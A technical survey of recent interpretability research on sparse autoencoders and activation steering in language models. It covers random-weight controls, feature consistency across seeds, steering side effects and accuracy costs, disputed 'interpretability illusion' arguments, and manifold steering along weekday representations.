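Researchers usually label a feature by showing a language model the texts on which it is most active. They then test the label by having a model use it to predict where the feature is active in other texts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to SAEs for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for copies of those models with random weights. For the largest model, the label scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In a further control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, the scores fell to near chance.

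A network with random weights still gives each word a recognizable activation, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words and can be labeled accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in random models remained tied to one or a few words. The label scores missed this difference. A high label score therefore shows that the label describes when a feature is active, but it is weak evidence that the model learned the feature or uses it.

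Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In their most successful control, the decoder directions started random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. This control scored 0.87 on labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On RAVEL, the benchmark Sun and colleagues used for HyperDAS, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

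These directions are less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that value, which is a lot in 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the RAVEL score was 0.57 to 0.62, clearly below the trained SAE's but still surprisingly high for random directions. One reason may be that this test trains a mask to choose which of 73,728 features to copy from one entity to another, and training can find useful combinations even in a poor set of features.

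The results also vary by layer and task. Shi and colleagues point out that trained and control SAEs both scored near 0.5 on RAVEL at the other two sites tested, so only one site was informative. They also cite a test on indirect object identification, where a decoder frozen at random values did much worse than trained decoders.

Synthetic data let researchers check directly whether an SAE recovers the true features, because those features are known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active, recovered 43 percent. Concepts that rarely appear in text, including many dangerous ones, may therefore have no SAE feature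 of their own to edit.

### Retraining with another seed

If an SAE finds the model's own features, retraining it from different starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of independently trained SAEs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M, 42 percent were shared, and about 35 percent of one SAE's features appeared in none of eight others.

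Many of the unshared features had good labels, so an auditor can't identify them by checking whether their labels make sense. SAEs trained with a penalty on feature values were more consistent across training runs than TopK SAEs, even though TopK did best in the synthetic test. Smaller SAEs were also more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3 percent match across five runs for an SAE with 15 features. *Aligned Training* (2026) made larger SAEs more consistent by tying each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction.

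SAEs from different training runs disagree partly in how they divide up the same space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features that rarely reappeared across runs still lay in low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. This suggests caution about calling an edited direction "the model's deception feature" unless a second SAE contains the same direction. The edit itself is the same whether or not another SAE would find its direction.

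### Predicting side effects from the SAE

Steering along a feature's direction should disturb more of the other features if many of their directions are close to it, so this overlap might predict side effects before steering. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested this on 300 features in each of four models. Each edit added the feature's decoder direction at the last token, and Duan measured the edit's stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently the edit changes the model's output scores in the same direction across contexts (1 is perfect). Collateral is the number of later-layer features that move by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

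Duan then fitted a regression to predict these from statistics available without steering, such as how crowded the feature's neighbourhood is, which features tend to be active together and which words the direction favours. Predicted and measured collateral counts, before division by effect size, had rank correlations of 0.38 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.56 to 0.63 on the other models. In a stricter test, Duan ranked unseen features and steered with those predicted to be cleanest and messiest, in new contexts:

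| Model | Stability: clean | Stability: messy | Collateral: clean | Collateral: messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures. The difference in collateral on Pythia and the differences in stability on Gemma and Llama could be due to chance. The best single predictor changed from model to model, so an auditor has to steer with a sample of features and fit the regression to the results before using it on the remaining features.

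I find the low stability on the two larger models more important than the ranking. Even the features predicted to be clean scored about 0.2, so the same vector changed the output in quite different ways depending on the text. An auditor who knows the exact displacement at one layer evidently still knows little about the output.

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) used the geometry of the decoder directions to predict how strongly one must steer with a feature to get a fixed effect. The rank correlation reached 0.546 in absolute value but weakened in deep layers. On Qwen3-8B, the geometry predicted only whether a feature would respond at all.

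### The cost to other abilities

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured what feature steering does to a model's ability to answer exam questions. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that takes a request such as "be funny", picks several SAE features and sets their values. The models answered 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, under each of 14 requests. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each answer fitted the request and how coherent it was, both on scales that run up to 5:

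| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the small model and 13 on the large one. The loss varied widely between requests. Accuracy on the 8B model was 60.8 percent when Auto Steer made it concise and 24.7 percent when Auto Steer made it "educational and accessible". Part of the loss came from responses without a properly marked answer, which counted as wrong.

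Prompting preserved accuracy, but it hardly changed the 70B model's behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy prompting would lose if it changed the behaviour as much as Auto Steer did. Sprejer and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to similar methods. I am less sure, because they tested Auto Steer only with the features and strengths it selected, and a weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy. They also did not compare it with other activation edits, and a fixed vector of the same strength might have reduced accuracy as much.

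### Choosing better features

SAEs did poorly on AxBench, but Arad and colleagues argue that much of the problem came from the choice of features. They distinguish input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which make the model produce something. When they strongly amplified an input feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active on the word "primary", the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying an output feature for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones, and few features were both.

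To find output features, Arad and colleagues list the 20 words that a feature's decoder direction most strongly promotes, according to the model's output matrix. They then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt and record how much the probability of the highest-ranked of these words increases. This requires one run of the model per feature and no labelled data.

On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are gains of 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold over the unfiltered features. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, comparing their results with the lower SAE scores that Wu and colleagues reported (0.191 and 0.140). At layer 31, the filtered features scored higher than ReFT-r1 (0.401) but lower than prompting (1.072). The filter also discards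 concepts whose features have low output scores, while the averages for the other methods include every concept.

*From Input to Output* (2026) measures the steering score at every share of features kept. In one filter, a language model judges descriptions of both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. On Gemma-2-2B, this filter did 30.5 percent better than the output-score filter and 23.2 percent better than no filter, which implies that the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter.

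Feature selection can also use labels. According to Shi and colleagues, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replaced AxBench's automatic feature labels with supervised ones, which brought SAE steering close to a fine-tuning baseline but still below prompting. This gives up the SAE's main convenience, which is that it needs no labels. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best choice, and that it can help to add similar features, since the concept may be split across them.

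The strongest case for SAE edits may be removing an unwanted cue that nobody has labelled. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues, called SHIFT, on a classifier that predicts people's professions from biographies. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A person read the labels of the 67 features that most affected the classifier in Pythia-70M and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced test data, the lowest accuracy for any group rose from 24.4 to 76.0 percent, while removing 55 random features left it at 24.4. On Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised it from 18.2 to 50.0 percent, and retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 92.9.

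The person needed to know that gender was the unwanted cue, but not the gender of anyone in the data. LEACE would have needed a gender label for each biography. The experiment included no supervised gender direction, so it doesn't show whether working without those labels lowers accuracy, or by how much.

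## Whether edited activations stay within the model's normal range

A fixed vector is easy to audit at the layer where a researcher adds it, but it can push an activation out of the model's normal range. If the model's own activations lie along a curve, adding a fixed vector moves an activation in a straight line, which can take it off the curve. An edit that keeps the activation on the curve has to be more expressive, but it would also make for a more trustworthy experiment.

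### A linear edit through an inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has three hidden neurons. It takes a number x and computes

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

so the output always equals the input. The output ignores h₁. The second neuron is 0 for every input, although changing it would change the output. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

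Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 but takes the activation's component along one direction from a run on x = 5:

| Direction | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last edit changes h₁ and h₂ and gives the same output as the edit of h₃, although neither h₁ nor h₂ carries x to the output in an ordinary run. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs determines the size of the edit. The edit also raises h₂, and this changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant.

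Transformers have plenty of room for such combinations. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so the output ignores at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for the order of the two names in the indirect object task. They searched the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the residual stream after it. They then removed from each direction the part that later computation ignores. (For the residual stream, they used the part that three attention heads known to copy the name don't read.)

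The table shows how much each edit reduced the log-odds of the right name against the wrong one, and how often the model's answer flipped. A reduction above 100 percent means the average log-odds favor the wrong name.

| What they replaced | Reduction in log-odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
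| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when a component that cannot affect the output by itself is removed, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect under the same test. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly favors the correct name. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Both edits are linear and one-dimensional, and the same method found both, so the function class and training objective don't show which one is misleading. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a token position has to pass through, and checking more than the effect on the output.

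### What remains disputed

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Natural activations usually vary in some directions that the next computation ignores, as h₁ does in the small network, and a correct description of a representation may include those directions. They also argue that h₃, the direction Makelov and colleagues consider correct, fails the test of removing the ignored part. The output ignores h₁ and any change in which h₃ rises by twice as much as h₂ falls. Removing both ignored components from the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an edit with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

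However, this result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues edit along the direction of the remaining part, which means rescaling it to length 1. A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would weaken the edit further, but it makes the effect five times as large, so the output is 5 again and h₃ passes. The test still has a problem in this network. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its ignored part leaves a multiple of the same vector.

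Wu and colleagues also consider flipping 4.2 percent of answers a failure to find anything. They point out that log-odds can halve without any real change in behaviour, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example doesn't fit GPT-2, which on average favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7 percent brings this down to roughly 6 to 1, which Makelov and colleagues argue is a large effect for one component when several contribute to the behaviour. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger, because that experiment trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

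Wu and colleagues repeated the search and agree with Makelov and colleagues on the main measurements. They flipped about 70 percent of answers from the residual stream and 4 percent from the MLP. The two groups disagree about what counts as a real mechanism. One could describe the MLP as containing two directions whose effects normally cancel, and the edit as changing only one. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible and that they have no general definition of the true explanation. In their three-neuron network, rotating the coordinates makes the misleading direction play the role of h₃. But they find cancellation implausible in GPT-2 because the effect remains when the weights are random. On either description, the MLP's net contribution on ordinary inputs is close to zero, so the edit isn't evidence that the model normally relies on the MLP to choose the name.

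### How far common edits move activations

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* compared edited activations with natural ones for three kinds of edit. The main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three kinds of edit, this distance was larger between edited and natural activations than between two sets of natural activations. The difference-in-means test used 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The SAE test used 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model, and the DAS test used 1,000 from an earlier Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

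The SAE result measures only the effect of reconstruction, because the researchers dropped the error term without changing any features. An edit that adds the error term back would avoid this particular divergence.

Some divergence is unavoidable when an edit swaps coordinates between inputs. Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The paper proves that swaps always stay inside a set only if the set contains every combination of its coordinates' values, as a rectangle aligned with the axes does. DAS with an orthogonal map swaps coordinates after a rotation, so the same condition applies in the rotated coordinates.

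### Harmless and harmful divergence

The three-neuron network's natural activations have the form (x, 0, x), so even the correct edit, which produces (1, 0, 5), leaves the normal range. The paper calls a divergence harmless to a claim about a computation if it lies in that computation's null-space, meaning it never changes the result. The edited activation differs from (5, 0, 5), the network's own activation for x = 5, only in h₁, which doesn't affect the output.

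By that definition, the misleading edit also looks harmless. Its activation, (3, 2, 1), differs from (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4), and the effects of the last two changes on the output cancel. This divergence doesn't matter if the claim is only that the activation makes the network output 5, but it does matter for a claim about which neuron carries x, because h₂ now contributes 4 of the 5. The paper also emphasizes that harm depends on the claim, and it has no general method for identifying harmful divergence.

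Another example in the paper shows how the difference in means can activate a unit that natural inputs leave silent. Four activation coordinates feed three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive. The difference-in-means vector from class B to class A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

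| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector moves both B activations into class A, as intended. But the first changes class only because the vector changes u₃, which is zero for every natural activation of either class. A researcher who checked only the classifications would miss this.

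The unusual activation can also cause problems that appear only in some contexts. The paper adds a third class, C, whose score depends on u₃ and on a number supplied by the context. An input is classified as C when that number exceeds a threshold, which is 1.25 for an unedited input and 0.75 for the first edited input. Tests in contexts where the number is below 0.75 would not reveal the problem.

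### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

The paper's remedy is an extra term in the training loss. For each swap, the researcher collects natural activations from inputs that already have the variable values the swap should produce. Their average h* becomes a target for the edited activation h':

L = L_DAS + ε · ½[‖h' − h*‖² − cos(h', h*)]

With a small weight ε, this reduced the divergence of DAS edits on the 7-billion-parameter model without lowering interchange accuracy.

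In a second experiment, on synthetic activations with ten classes, the researchers trained the edit with either the behavioural loss alone or a version of the new loss alone. The earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions was 0.032 with the behavioural loss and 0.007 with the new one, and interchange accuracy was above 99 percent for both. When they trained edits on one cluster of classes and tested them on another, those trained with the new loss transferred better, and edits with less divergence in training tended to transfer better. This result is useful because it links staying in the normal range to transfer, which researchers can measure independently, but so far it comes only from synthetic data.

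The average of natural activations may not be natural itself, though. In the example with three units, the mean of class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero at this mean, so the network doesn't assign it to class A. A loss that pulls edits towards the mean would therefore favor an activation that no input produces and that doesn't have the intended effect. Using the nearest natural activation of the right class as the target would avoid this.

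### Following a curve through the weekdays

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes edits that follow a curve through natural activations. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. They kept the 64 directions along which these activations varied most and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages form a ring in calendar order, connected by a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces.

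The edit replaces the activation's 64 coordinates with those of a point on the curve and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For comparison, Wurgaft and colleagues used points on the straight line between two averages. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Friday would be 22 percent of the way from the centre to the ring, far from any day's position. In the demonstration that accompanies Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the curved path moves the model's answer from Monday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. Along the straight path, the model gives much of the probability to words that aren't days.

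To compare the paths numerically, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's unedited output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it. To test the reverse, they chose a path along the output curve, searched for activations that produce it, and used R² (where 1 is a perfect match) to measure how closely these activations followed the activation curve.

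| Task | Output deviation, curve | Output deviation, line | R², activations found in reverse | R², line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved path deviates less on every task, by a factor of about 2.8 on average. It also adds little work for an auditor. Once the 64 directions are fixed, seven points with 64 coordinates each and their positions along the ring determine the weekday curve, so an auditor can calculate every possible edit in advance. The curve was fitted without using the edited model's outputs, so unlike a DAS direction, it could not have been trained to produce arbitrary answers. The curved coordinates of Curveball Steering are harder to inspect because they have only an approximate inverse.

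However, the comparison covers only partial edits. Both paths start and end at the same averages, so a full edit to "Friday" produces the same activation on either path. The curve through the outputs is also interpolated between seven averages, so a low deviation between two days shows only that the two fitted curves agree there. The model may never produce such outputs without an edit.

Position in space is a better test than day of the week, because there are real positions between any two points. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car climbing a hill, then steered its activations from one position to another. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line produced a blurred or ambiguous car that then jumped to its destination. These frames are good evidence for the curved edit. The reported correlation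 of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and the output curve is much weaker evidence, because in this experiment the researchers computed the output probabilities from the activations' distances to the average activation for each position.

### Activations between the days

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the parts of the weekday curve between the days represent anything in the model. They again used Llama 3.1 8B, but moved the activation of the weekday's own token in equal steps along a curve fitted at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the same kind of movement changed the output smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found.

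They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days and rose between them. Earlier studies had found that natural activations tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, so this suggests the stretches between days are outside the normal range. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how reliable this indicator is.

If the ring represented time continuously, late Monday should lie partway to Tuesday. Stating a clock time shifted activations in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

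Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre of the ring as the two days became equally likely, but stayed lined up with one day or the other. Some natural activations lie well inside the ring, so distance from the fitted curve is not a reliable measure of how unnatural an activation is.

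In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the distance between neighbouring days. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the scatter fell to 0.23. An edit that writes a point of the average curve into the activation can erase the shift, whereas adding a fixed vector, the difference between two days' averages, preserves it. The fixed vector may therefore be the more natural edit for changing a known day into another.

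These results don't rule out useful curves for other concepts. Weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. But a smooth curve through the seven weekday averages is not evidence of what lies between them, so an auditor has to look for inputs whose activations fall there.

### Natural activations with the wrong content

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting edits to natural activations also helps with the problem raised by Sutter and colleagues, that a flexible enough map can match a network to almost any algorithm. It would rule out some false matches, including those that depend on activations no input produces, but not all of them. For example, a researcher who wants to change one variable of a hypothesised algorithm might replace the whole activation with one from an input that has the desired values. The edited activation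 is natural, and if the model solves the task, the answer will usually be right. But the edit would succeed even if the layer held only the final answer, so it doesn't show that the layer represents the variable separately.

Comparing whole sets of activations can miss mistakes too. If an edit swapped the activations of Monday sentences with those of Friday sentences, the full set of activations would be unchanged and the earth mover's distance would be zero. The paper on divergence partly avoids this by comparing edited activations with natural ones that have the intended value. Even then, an activation edited at one token may not fit its context, because the other positions still carry information from the original text and the model may never produce that combination naturally.

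For some edits, a researcher can check whether the edited activations are normal by changing the text. If an edit is meant to change "Monday" to "Friday", they can make that change in the prompt, run the unedited model, and compare its activations with the edited ones at the same layer and at every later position. Edits to politeness or honesty have no single equivalent rewrite, since there are many ways to make a text more polite, and they change other things as well.
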